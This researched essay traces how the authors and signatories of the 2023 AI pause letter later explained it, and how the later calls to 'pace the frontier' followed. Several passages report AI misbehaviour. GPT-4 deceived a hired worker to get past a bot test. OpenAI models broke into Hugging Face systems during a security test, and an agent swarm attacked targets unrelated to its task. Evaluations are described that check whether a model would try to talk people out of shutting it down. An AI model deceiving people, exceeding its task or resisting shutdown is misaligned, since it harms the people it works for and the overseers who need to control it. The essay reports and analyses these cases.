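# How the authors and signatories of the 2023 AI pause letter later explained it

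## What the pause letter asked for, and why it was read as a prediction

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. In it, FLI asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and pass many exams. More than 30,000 people have signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the techniques behind such models, and Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company in 2023.

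No laboratory paused. Larger models followed without the catastrophe that many readers thought the signatories had predicted, and some commentators decided that the warnings had been a false alarm. The lack of a catastrophe would count against a prediction about the next model, but it would not settle whether the letter was right to complain about companies racing each other or to demand outside control. FLI's leaders and several signatories have explained what they meant, some in the spring of 2023 and others only after later models had appeared.

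### How the letter came out

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after its chatbot ChatGPT. Earlier generations had been further apart. WIRED's report on the letter, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, dates GPT-2 to February 2019 and GPT-3 to June 2020. Microsoft had also invested $10 billion in OpenAI and was using its technology in the Bing search engine. Google, which had held back its own language models over ethical concerns, rushed out a competing chatbot called Bard.

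The letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, covered it for Fortune on the morning of 29 March, and a New York Times passage quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* also dates the release to that Wednesday. The two dates probably differ because FLI was circulating the text under embargo when someone shared it early on social media. FLI uses the earlier date, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, marked the first anniversary on 22 March.

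After the leak, pranksters added false names to the list through FLI's web form, which accepted signatures without checking them. In a discussion of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, commenters pointed out that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was listed but had not signed. FLI removed false entries and began verifying the names it displayed at the top.

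Signature counts therefore need a date and should be treated with caution. Kahn gave a count of more than 1,100 for 29 March, while Gizmodo (2023), looking back in October, gave more than 500 for the same day. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported over 30,000 two days after the release. But a PDF the Future of Life Institute (FLI) created on 5 May shows 27,565, and the letter's web page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The 30,000 figure may have included names that FLI had not yet checked.

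Who wrote the letter matters more for judging later explanations than how many people signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI's staff wrote the text in consultation with the heads of several nonprofits and experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The other signatories learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, can therefore explain what the organisation intended, while Musk and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus can explain only why they signed. FLI acknowledged at the time that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter.

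### The request and its conditions

The letter opens with the premise that AI systems that compete with human intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The footnote to that sentence cites works as different as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of language models that the linguist Emily Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others. Within a day, Bender rejected the connection on Twitter. She objected that the harms she had written about came from concentrated power, oppression and damage to the information and natural ecosystems, never from AI that was too powerful.

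The letter then asks all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It says the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories cannot arrange this quickly. FLI did not describe how anyone would verify compliance, which both Kahn and WIRED noticed on the first day.

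The letter asked for a pause in training, the stage at which a company builds a new model. It did not ask anyone to stop using existing models or to stop most AI research, which FLI wanted to redirect towards making current systems more accurate, transparent and reliable. Bengio stressed the same limit in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, where he answered questions about his signature.

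The earlier draft that WIRED first quoted extended the pause to "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company was not training GPT-5, and FLI's final text does not mention that model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the denial in April and complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The deletion has some bearing on the later dispute because the final letter does not refer to any particular future product, although most readers kept discussing it as though it did.

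FLI also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal law, where it protects the accused, but here it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company has to show that its system is safe, without critics first having to show that it is dangerous. In a footnote, FLI cites a much milder standard as precedent. The principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, require only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk".

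In parallel, developers were to work with policymakers on a list of governance measures:

- new regulatory authorities for AI;
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic and of tracing leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical safety research;
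- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

On 12 April FLI published a separate paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*. The regulators and liability laws it recommends take years to establish, so it appears to be a programme for long-term control of the industry, with a short halt to get it started.

### Where the forecast reading comes from

Readers took FLI and its signatories to be predicting serious harm from the next model after GPT-4, and anyone who reads the following passages together will probably do the same. Directly after the statement that current systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" come four questions, about propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and finally, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The sentence "That point is now" appears soon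 afterwards, and the next paragraph asks for an immediate halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the best model on the market. In the closing lines, FLI notes that society has paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, and a footnote lists human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

The letter's wording is more cautious than its tone. It says that AI systems "can" pose risks and that nonhuman minds "might eventually" replace people. Its four sentences about propaganda, jobs and control are questions about what society should permit, and they give no dates. "That point is now" follows a quotation from OpenAI, which said that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of the computing power they use. In that context, the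 sentence means that oversight is needed now, and it leaves open when the danger would arrive.

In the letter's one unqualified prediction, FLI wrote of the economic and political disruptions "that AI will cause", singling out democracy. FLI was referring to AI in general and named no model or year. The letter gives no probabilities and does not describe what a successor to GPT-4 would do.

Other sentences fit the race argument, which says that competition makes companies move faster than is safe, so none can slow down alone. The laboratories, in FLI's words, were "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The race argument explains why the pause had to include all key actors, since a company that stopped alone would only give up its lead to the others. The passage also conflicts with reading the letter as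 a forecast, because a confident prediction about the next system would undercut the complaint that nobody can predict these systems.

The letter's text gives the firmest support to the oversight argument, which is that nobody should build powerful systems without outside rules, audits and accountability. The letter says that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It also says that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and that systems with larger possible effects require more confidence. The letter's calls for protocols and auditors, and most of its governance proposals, follow from the oversight principle.

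On the day the letter appeared, Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had signed it, told WIRED that he disagreed with parts of it and was not personally worried about existential dangers. "This shouldn't be a race to build the next model," he said. He signed because he thought people had barely had time to explore the uses and misuses of ChatGPT before GPT-4 replaced it.

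Still, the race and oversight arguments do not explain why the line should be just above GPT-4, since they would have applied to GPT-3 as well and would apply to any model after GPT-5. Placing the line there depends on a belief about how close the danger was, and the letter sounds alarmed but gives no reason for that belief.

### What FLI added two days later

FLI published its questions and answers on 31 March, before anyone could know how later models would behave, so they are some of the best evidence of what the organisation meant. FLI warned that the answers were its own and did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

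FLI said that most researchers regarded the total computation used in training as a good proxy for how powerful a model is. A pause could therefore cover all training runs above some amount of computation. This makes "more powerful than GPT-4" measurable in principle, because an inspector can count chips and hours without defining intelligence. But FLI gave no figure for the threshold, and OpenAI had kept technical details of GPT-4 secret, so outsiders could not have calculated one with any confidence.

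FLI said its "central hope" was that companies then racing each other would use the pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It believed that the laboratories would like to stop but felt competitive pressure to go on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This is the race argument, and it is a contemporaneous account, meaning an explanation given in March or April 2023.

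FLI also conceded that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", though the pause could help by channelling political will. So the six months were never an estimate of how long it would take to make AI safe.

The answers on hype come closest to a forecast. FLI said it assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost any mental task, was possible and would come sooner than many had expected. It then qualified this: "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", but if not, the consequences for society would be profound. FLI told readers who still thought AGI was hype that systems were growing more powerful and that nobody knew their upper bound. It cited harms already on record, including one case in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to design biochemical weapons and another in which GPT-4 deceived a hired worker into solving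 a test meant to keep bots out.

In a newsletter the same day, Akhil similarly admitted that nobody can know with certainty how close AGI is, and gave as the key message that "Our societies need time to adapt". FLI was plainly worried about where the technology was heading and expected it to get there fairly soon, but it did not predict what the next model would do.

### The first objections

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, asked the signatories four questions in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. Would their reasoning also have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet? Why should the pause last six months, rather than six weeks or six years? How would anybody know it was safe to resume? And hadn't some of them been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier?

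He wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to persuade him to support a pause, but he could not find a coherent reason to stop at that point. The story that begins with training GPT-5 and ends with everyone's death had "a few too many gaps" for him. He could as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from various human stupidities.

Aaronson thought one group, the followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, could answer all four questions. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wanted a complete shutdown of AI scaling and considered six months far too little. His followers hold that AI could become to humans what humans are to orangutans, and that it will be safe to go on only when researchers can explain mathematically why their systems will do no harm. The letter's drafters had offered audited protocols as a partial answer to the question about resuming. But a safety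 standard is of little use without a way to test whether a system meets it. One LessWrong commenter refused to sign for this reason, believing that no existing audit could prove a future system safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Another replied that the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, so a person with those doubts could sign it as a call for an indefinite pause. The drafters' wording was open enough to support both readings.

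Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the letter from the other side in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were the right subjects, but argued that in each case FLI had picked a speculative version of the problem and passed over the one already hurting people. On misinformation, FLI feared floods of machine-made propaganda, while they worried about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On labour, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, rather than the automation of all jobs. On safety, they were concerned with ordinary security holes, such as chatbots that leak confidential details, instead of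 the loss of civilization.

They also objected on practical grounds that a pause treats AI like nuclear weapons or cloning, which a few institutions control at great expense. Language models were far cheaper, the know-how was widespread, and a compressed model in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. They also thought that size was no longer the main source of new capability, and that new risks would come mainly from the thousands of applications that companies were building with existing models. If so, a limit on the largest training runs would miss most of the new risks. They preferred to address these through product safety and consumer protection law.

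Aaronson found the case for imminent danger incomplete. Kapoor and Narayanan thought FLI was worried about the wrong dangers and was exaggerating what the models could do. It was too early for either reply to accuse FLI of a failed prediction, but both assumed that the letter's argument depended on extreme scenarios, which later made it easy to judge the letter as a forecast.

### The false-alarm charge

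Six months later, the letter was usually judged ineffective. Gizmodo observed that the supposed pause had worked more like a starting gun. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, accused the letter's authors of "virtue signaling" that had damaged their credibility with developers. The same article credits them with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. These assessments concern the letter's influence, not whether its warning was correct.

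A separate charge is that the warning was false. Ronald Bailey made an early version of it in the libertarian magazine Reason in June 2023, when he remarked of the letter that doomsayers have a long record of being wrong. He allowed that some of the signatories were serious people. No successor to GPT-4 had yet appeared, so Bailey was arguing from the failure of earlier alarms in other fields.

The argument from uneventful releases became prominent in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and the public was disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced his statement with approval in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks observed that the leading models were clustering around similar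 scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. He reasoned that none of this should happen if one model were improving itself so fast that it left all others behind. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that the episode would make preparing for far more powerful AI seem less urgent to policymakers.

Sacks did not name the pause letter. He was criticizing the theory of a "rapid take-off", in which an AI redesigns itself into a superintelligence before anyone else can catch up. That theory does not appear in FLI's text, and several companies overtaking one another is close to what FLI was complaining about. Sacks's remarks count against the letter only if one already reads it as a forecast. His evidence has also aged, and he himself warned that the situation could change. On 1 August 2026, FLI reported a loss-of-control incident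 at OpenAI in the newsletter Akhil had once used to announce the letter. An incident more than three years later does not confirm a prediction about the model after GPT-4, if anyone made one, but it does make "nothing happened" a poor summary of the period.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, defended repeated warnings in general in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). He argued that "maybe it will happen now" is not a failed prediction if it does not happen now. In his example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor objects at 100 mg, 250 mg and 500 mg that nobody knows whether the dose is safe, and each time the patient takes it and is fine. The patient then dismisses the doctor as a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

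The defence works only if the signatories thought a disaster was possible but unlikely. Suppose one person gives each new model a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster and another gives it 2 percent. If the risks are independent, the first person should expect three releases in a row without a disaster about one time in eight, and the second about 94 times in a hundred. Three such releases would therefore count heavily against the first estimate and hardly at all against the second. FLI's text gives no number, so judging the defence requires finding out what odds the signatories believed.

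### Three claims inside one warning

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The strongest is that the next model will do grave harm. This is an ordinary prediction, and a release without such harm refutes it. Anyone who predicted this of the first model more powerful than GPT-4 was wrong.

A more modest claim is that nobody can rule out grave harm. A release without incident is little evidence against this claim, because it doesn't show that anyone could have ruled out harm beforehand. Better evidence would be a method that could have done so, such as tests that reliably reveal what a model can do, or a theory with a record of correctly predicting, before training, which abilities will emerge. Aaronson's question about the printing press raises a different objection. The claim may be true and still give no reason to stop, because it is true of nearly every new technology.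 Defenders of the claim have to show that the worst case is bad enough, or near enough, to set AI apart from other technologies.

The claim that no one should race ahead without oversight is mainly a judgement about how a society ought to make decisions, but it depends partly on facts. Evidence that companies under heavy competition keep to their own safety rules would weaken it, as would evidence that outside control makes matters worse, which critics in 2023 expected. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, told his followers that governments pausing technologies they do not understand would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent. Narayanan suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later explained that he had refused to sign partly because chips would keep improving during a long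 moratorium, and far more people could then join the race when it ended. These are serious objections to a pause, and the fact that GPT-5 proved harmless neither strengthens nor weakens them.

A person can hold all three claims, or only the last. If someone warns in terms of the boldest claim and, when nothing happens, says he only ever meant the mildest, that could equally be an honest clarification or a convenient retreat.

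### How to test an explanation

Three tests help to tell whether someone was clarifying their position or retreating from it. One is whether they gave the same explanation in spring 2023. People who explained themselves after the six months had run out, or after later models had appeared, may have been sincere, but they already knew which version of the warning would look best. Bengio's answers about his signature and researchers' interviews with signatories are valuable because they record what people said early on.

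The letter's text should also support the explanation. This test is strict for FLI, which chose the wording, and looser for someone who only signed the letter. A signatory may have had a private reason that the letter doesn't mention, which would explain why they signed but not why the letter says what it does.

The last test is what signatories did after the letter. A signatory who wanted outside oversight should have kept asking for it once press coverage declined, and one who thought the race itself was the danger had a reason to stay out of it. Musk is the obvious hard case because his signature and his new AI company came a few months apart. Conduct is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because if the race argument is right, people who fear a race will sometimes feel compelled to join it.

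## Max Tegmark: making it acceptable to discuss a slowdown

Max Tegmark, FLI's president and co-founder, is a physicist and AI researcher at MIT. When the letter's six-month period ended in September 2023, journalists asked him what the letter had been for. He said he had wanted to make it respectable to worry about AI in public and had not expected a pause.

### An aim other than a pause

In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, an interview with Albergotti (2023) for the news site Semafor, Tegmark said that AI had moved faster than most experts expected, and that many people were anxious about it but kept quiet for fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". His key goal was "to make people feel safe having the conversation" about whether to go on at full speed or slow some things down. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he said, and the scale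 of the public response overwhelmed him.

Tegmark still wanted a slowdown. His model was the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a drug off the market until the company has convinced experts that its benefits outweigh its risks. When Albergotti objected that a system has to be built before it can be tested, Tegmark pointed to biology, where governments also supervise the most dangerous research. Albergotti cited laboratory leaks as evidence that such supervision fails, but Tegmark thought they were a reason for stricter rules.

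He also wanted chip makers to check who their biggest customers are, and he wanted clearer laws making AI companies liable for harm their systems cause. He accepted that a lawsuit would be no use after human extinction, but he expected smaller disasters first and thought liability for those would make companies more cautious.

The letter proposed a pause to allow time for new rules. By September, Tegmark was proposing the reverse order, in which governments would set safety standards first and any company that could not yet meet them would have to wait. This would not require laboratories to pause voluntarily, which none had done by then.

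### What he said before the letter came out

Tegmark recorded a long conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman a few hours before FLI released the letter, so it shows his thinking before he saw the public response. According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a summary of the episode, he wanted public pressure on the whole sector, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, so that the main developers could all pause together. The pause would give the laboratories time to coordinate on safety and society time to adapt. He compared this with the 1970s, when biologists held back from gene editing because they could not predict where it would lead.

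This is a plan for an actual pause, and it matches the hope FLI stated two days after the release. Neither source says that the pause was unlikely or that the real purpose was to start a conversation.

The other half of his explanation does go back to the spring. He complained to Fridman that there was hardly any serious public debate about a technology that might be the best or the last thing to happen to humanity, but he also said that AI safety, once thought kooky, was by then completely mainstream. The second remark is hard to reconcile with his later picture of worried people afraid to speak, unless he meant that researchers could discuss safety among themselves while hardly anyone publicly proposed slowing down. He probably did mean that, since in September he wanted to legitimise discussion of speed in particular.

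Tegmark's account of "never expecting" a pause dates from after the outcome was known, while the wish for a public debate was expressed at the time. The two are compatible, because people often campaign for things they expect to lose, and the letter allowed for a refusal by proposing a government moratorium as a fallback. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that, two days after the letter's release, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai would not commit to a pause and saw problems with companies taking such a step collectively.

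Still, tens of thousands of people signed a demand that laboratories stop, and the demand failed. Tegmark may have been honest when he later described what he had privately expected, but his remark also makes the failure look smaller, and nothing he said in March confirms it.

### Why no company can stop alone

Tegmark's explanation for the failure, that the companies were caught in a race, hardly changed between March and September. He told Fridman that the heads of the leading companies were idealists who believed in AI's potential and were going faster than they felt comfortable with. He called the force pushing them Moloch, a nickname for situations in which everyone acts sensibly and the group ends up worse off. His examples include overfishing. In the Guardian that September, he said that many executives had privately wanted a pause.

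An example with two companies illustrates the argument. Each company either pauses or continues and gets a score, with a higher score meaning a better result for that company. The scores are only illustrative, as Tegmark gives no numbers.

| | Company B pauses | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

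If both companies pause, each keeps its share of the market and gains time to make its systems safe, so each scores 3. If only one pauses, the other takes the market and scores 4, while the company that paused scores 0. If both continue, neither gains on the other and both face more danger, so each scores 1.

If B pauses, A gets 3 points by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Continuing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both continue and end up with 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

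The result is the same even if A's chief executive cares about safety. Suppose the executive counts pausing as worth 2 extra points. If B continues, the executive now prefers to pause, by 2 points to 1, but the shareholders still prefer to continue, by 1 point to 0. Tegmark told Fridman that shareholders can replace an executive who slows down, so executives who want to stop need outside pressure on the whole industry as cover.

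The same table shows why he wants rules that bind everyone at once. If a government takes 2 points from A for continuing but not from B, A pauses, B continues, and B gets the market. If the penalty applies to both, a company whose rival pauses gets 2 by continuing and 3 by pausing, and a company whose rival continues gets -1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Both companies therefore do better by pausing, which gives them the result they wanted all along.

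Countries can race each other just as companies do, which is why critics of a pause so often bring up China. Tegmark told Albergotti that lobbyists exaggerate this problem to block regulation. He said China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than the United States had, because the Communist Party does not want a Chinese company to build something that could overthrow it. He thinks each government has its own reasons to restrain its companies, and that talks between governments can follow. He also rejects the idea that the winner of the race necessarily benefits, because if the first country to build superintelligence loses control of it, everyone loses, including that country.

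Tegmark's confidence about enforcement is less convincing. He said that inspectors could find the biggest computing centres because they use megawatts of power and are visible from space. But in the same interview he said that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, and that engineers would eventually get similar abilities out of far less hardware. If he is right, a rule based on counting chips will become less effective over time.

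### The dates he gave

Albergotti asked whether AI had progressed faster or slower than expected over the six months. Tegmark said it had progressed about as expected, and that the latest prediction for AGI was 2026. He cited a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, that superintelligence would follow within a year. He said he was "very humble" about his own ability to name a date. But company leaders and research colleagues had gone from talking about decades to talking about one or two years, and he thought it "quite likely that we're very close".

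The colleagues were wrong, since AGI had not arrived by September 2025, two years after that interview. In January 2026, according to Semafor, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still thought world-transforming AI could be two years away.

The 2026 date has held up much better, though it looks slightly early by a strict definition of AGI. AI systems now prove open mathematical conjectures, and Amodei wrote in November that AI was overtaking people "in domain after domain". But a joint statement signed in July by more than a thousand employees of the leading laboratories described the companies as possibly close to automating AI research, so they had not finished doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts, still thought superintelligence was a few years off when Rodriguez and Cox interviewed him that summer. With a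 looser definition, such as a system that can do most desk work given a clear brief, one could say the forecast came true. Either way, it was much closer than the expert opinion Tegmark contrasted it with, which three years earlier had put AGI decades away.

None of these dates implies that the next model after GPT-4 would do serious harm. Tegmark told Albergotti that companies were driving at full speed towards a cliff covered in fog, and that nobody knew exactly where the edge was. He had also used the cliff image with Fridman in March. Since he never said where the edge was, the image supports only the weaker claim that nobody can rule out serious harm.

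### How much credit the letter deserves

Tegmark saw the letter as a success because politicians had begun to ask about AI risk without embarrassment. The Senate had held hearings, people from far outside the field were saying that "tech bros" should not decide the future, and Britain was about to host the first international summit on the subject. He also mentioned a new poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

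After the letter, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 and Amodei to the Judiciary Committee in July. In November, the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed a declaration on AI risks at the British summit at Bletchley Park.

But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also new, and senators could hardly have ignored them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, also published the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. In its introduction, the Center wrote that people could still find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to overcome this obstacle. Tegmark had almost the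 same goal for the pause letter. If the obstacle was still there two months later, the letter had not removed it, and some of the credit for what happened afterward must go to the second statement.

The poll is even weaker evidence. Tegmark said that opinion had changed since the letter, but a single poll taken afterwards cannot show a change. That would require comparing it with a poll from before 29 March in which a similar sample answered the same question.

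The letter can most safely be credited with raising the question of a pause. Within two days of its release, Google's chief executive was asked about a pause on a podcast and had to answer. Three and a half years later, Amodei linked to the letter when he dated the idea of pausing or slowing AI. FLI had made a concrete proposal that people could be asked to accept or refuse. The hearings and the summit would probably have happened in some form without the letter, though perhaps later and with less talk of slowing down.

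The letter may also have contributed to a backlash. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024. He wrote that they called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash was inevitable. He did not name the pause letter, and his complaint was partly about sensational social media accounts. He also runs one of the companies the letter addressed, so he is not a neutral judge of which demands were extreme.

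### The race argument in 2026

By the summer of 2026, people inside the laboratories were making Tegmark's argument. In early July the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where Kokotajlo works, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the nonprofit wanted to slow research, force laboratories to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

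On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) listed Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories at launch. By the next day 1,224 people had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text, as the blog thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

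The signatories asked for much less than FLI had. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them, the policy writer Dean Ball, said that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. Tegmark, by contrast, had moved toward stricter limits. In 2025, the year FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence, he and Ball debated whether to ban it, according to Prometheus Root, a website that collects Tegmark's talks.

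*The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August post on thezvi, collects the arguments that followed. Policy analyst Samuel Hammond wrote that the companies closest to automating their own research were warning that they were unprepared for the result, but felt locked in a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. He proposed an industry agreement, exempt from parts of competition law, that would let companies share safety practices and coordinate delays.

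Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denied that the race was a prisoner's dilemma. He thought the danger was now so great that a laboratory should stop even if the others did not, and that one stopping would make it easier for the rest. The table shows what he means. Suppose each company that continues now creates extra danger that takes 2 points from both. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and only 2 by continuing. If B continues, A gets -2 by pausing and -3 by continuing. A is better off pausing whatever B does, so no government is needed to make it pause. Irving said that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. The race argument therefore gets weaker as the danger grows, provided that the people in charge can see the danger and count it as a loss to themselves.

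OpenAI's conduct that month partly supports both of them. During a security test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards OpenAI locked down a new model that had crossed the company's threshold for critical danger, and slowed development without waiting for its competitors. But Altman still intended to push for the model's release soon, and the company had no interest in a long pause.

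On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made the most prominent case for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind, he wrote, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of AI agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He didn't credit the 2023 letter. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Musk said they agreed with him.

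His plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators straight away and left the speed limits to be agreed with its rivals. This is what one would expect from Tegmark's argument, since slowing down alone might give competitors the lead and letting evaluators in does not.

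Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense back then", and asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment, meaning whether they do what people intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that today's models are worth studying, and that a year or two gained now could greatly reduce the risk.

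This is a good objection to the shared safety protocols FLI asked for, since they would have rested on research into GPT-4 and its contemporaries, much of which might have been out of date by 2026. It is a poor objection to the rest of the request. Tegmark told Albergotti that FLI wanted a pause on ever larger models so that policymaking could catch up, and legislators can set up a regulator or write a liability law without a deceptive model to study. In August 2026 Hammond wrote that there was still no law explicitly prohibiting a company from letting AI improve itself indefinitely. It is unclear whether Congress would have passed one during a six-month pause in 2023, and its record since then gives little reason to think so.

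Amodei (2026) also answers the race argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly puts pressure on the others to copy it. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. In the two-company example, this pressure is a bonus for restraint, and a bonus of more than 1 point would make pausing the better choice. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But his examples are of practices that spread, and he still wants the law to set speed limits, which suggests that the bonus is too small to make a company slow down alone. He continues to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

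In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, objects to who is proposing all this. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A speed limit on every company could favor the leader by making it harder for the others to catch up. The pause letter had a similar weakness, because a halt at GPT-4 would have frozen the race with OpenAI ahead.

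## Anthony Aguirre: no larger systems until they are shown to be safe

Tegmark talked mostly about what the letter had done for public debate. Anthony Aguirre, the cosmologist who runs FLI, responded more directly to the reading of the letter as a forecast. In an October 2023 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people concerned about AI risk post, he wrote that in his view FLI had called for a pause because companies were racing to run ever larger experiments without reasonable assurances of safety, not because of "any particular capability or risk".

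Aguirre gave this account after the letter's proposed six-month pause would have ended, but before any laboratory had released a clear successor to GPT-4. He therefore did not have to reconcile his position with a new model that had proved harmless.

### Hubinger's alternative

Aguirre was answering Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who had published *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) on 14 October. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's own commitment to hold back larger models if tests show dangers it cannot yet handle. Hubinger disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy, then the only one.

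He thought pause advocates were usefully building public support but lacked "any sort of coherent policy position", and that companies and governments did not know how to respond because nobody was asking them for anything specific. He wrote that nobody actually liked or was advocating the six-month pause. He argued that people who want a pause presumably have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to get that condition into scaling policies. He sympathised with people who have no such condition, and so want a permanent stop, but did not think a stop was realistic yet.

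Hubinger's plan relies on two kinds of test. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, such as copying itself and operating without human help. Researchers can train the model further on the task and see how well it does, and Hubinger believed careful engineering made the results reliable. A safety evaluation tests whether the model would actually try, for instance whether it would ever attempt to talk people out of shutting it down. Nobody knew how to do this reliably, and Hubinger expected it would require understanding what goes on inside a model rather than only watching its behaviour.

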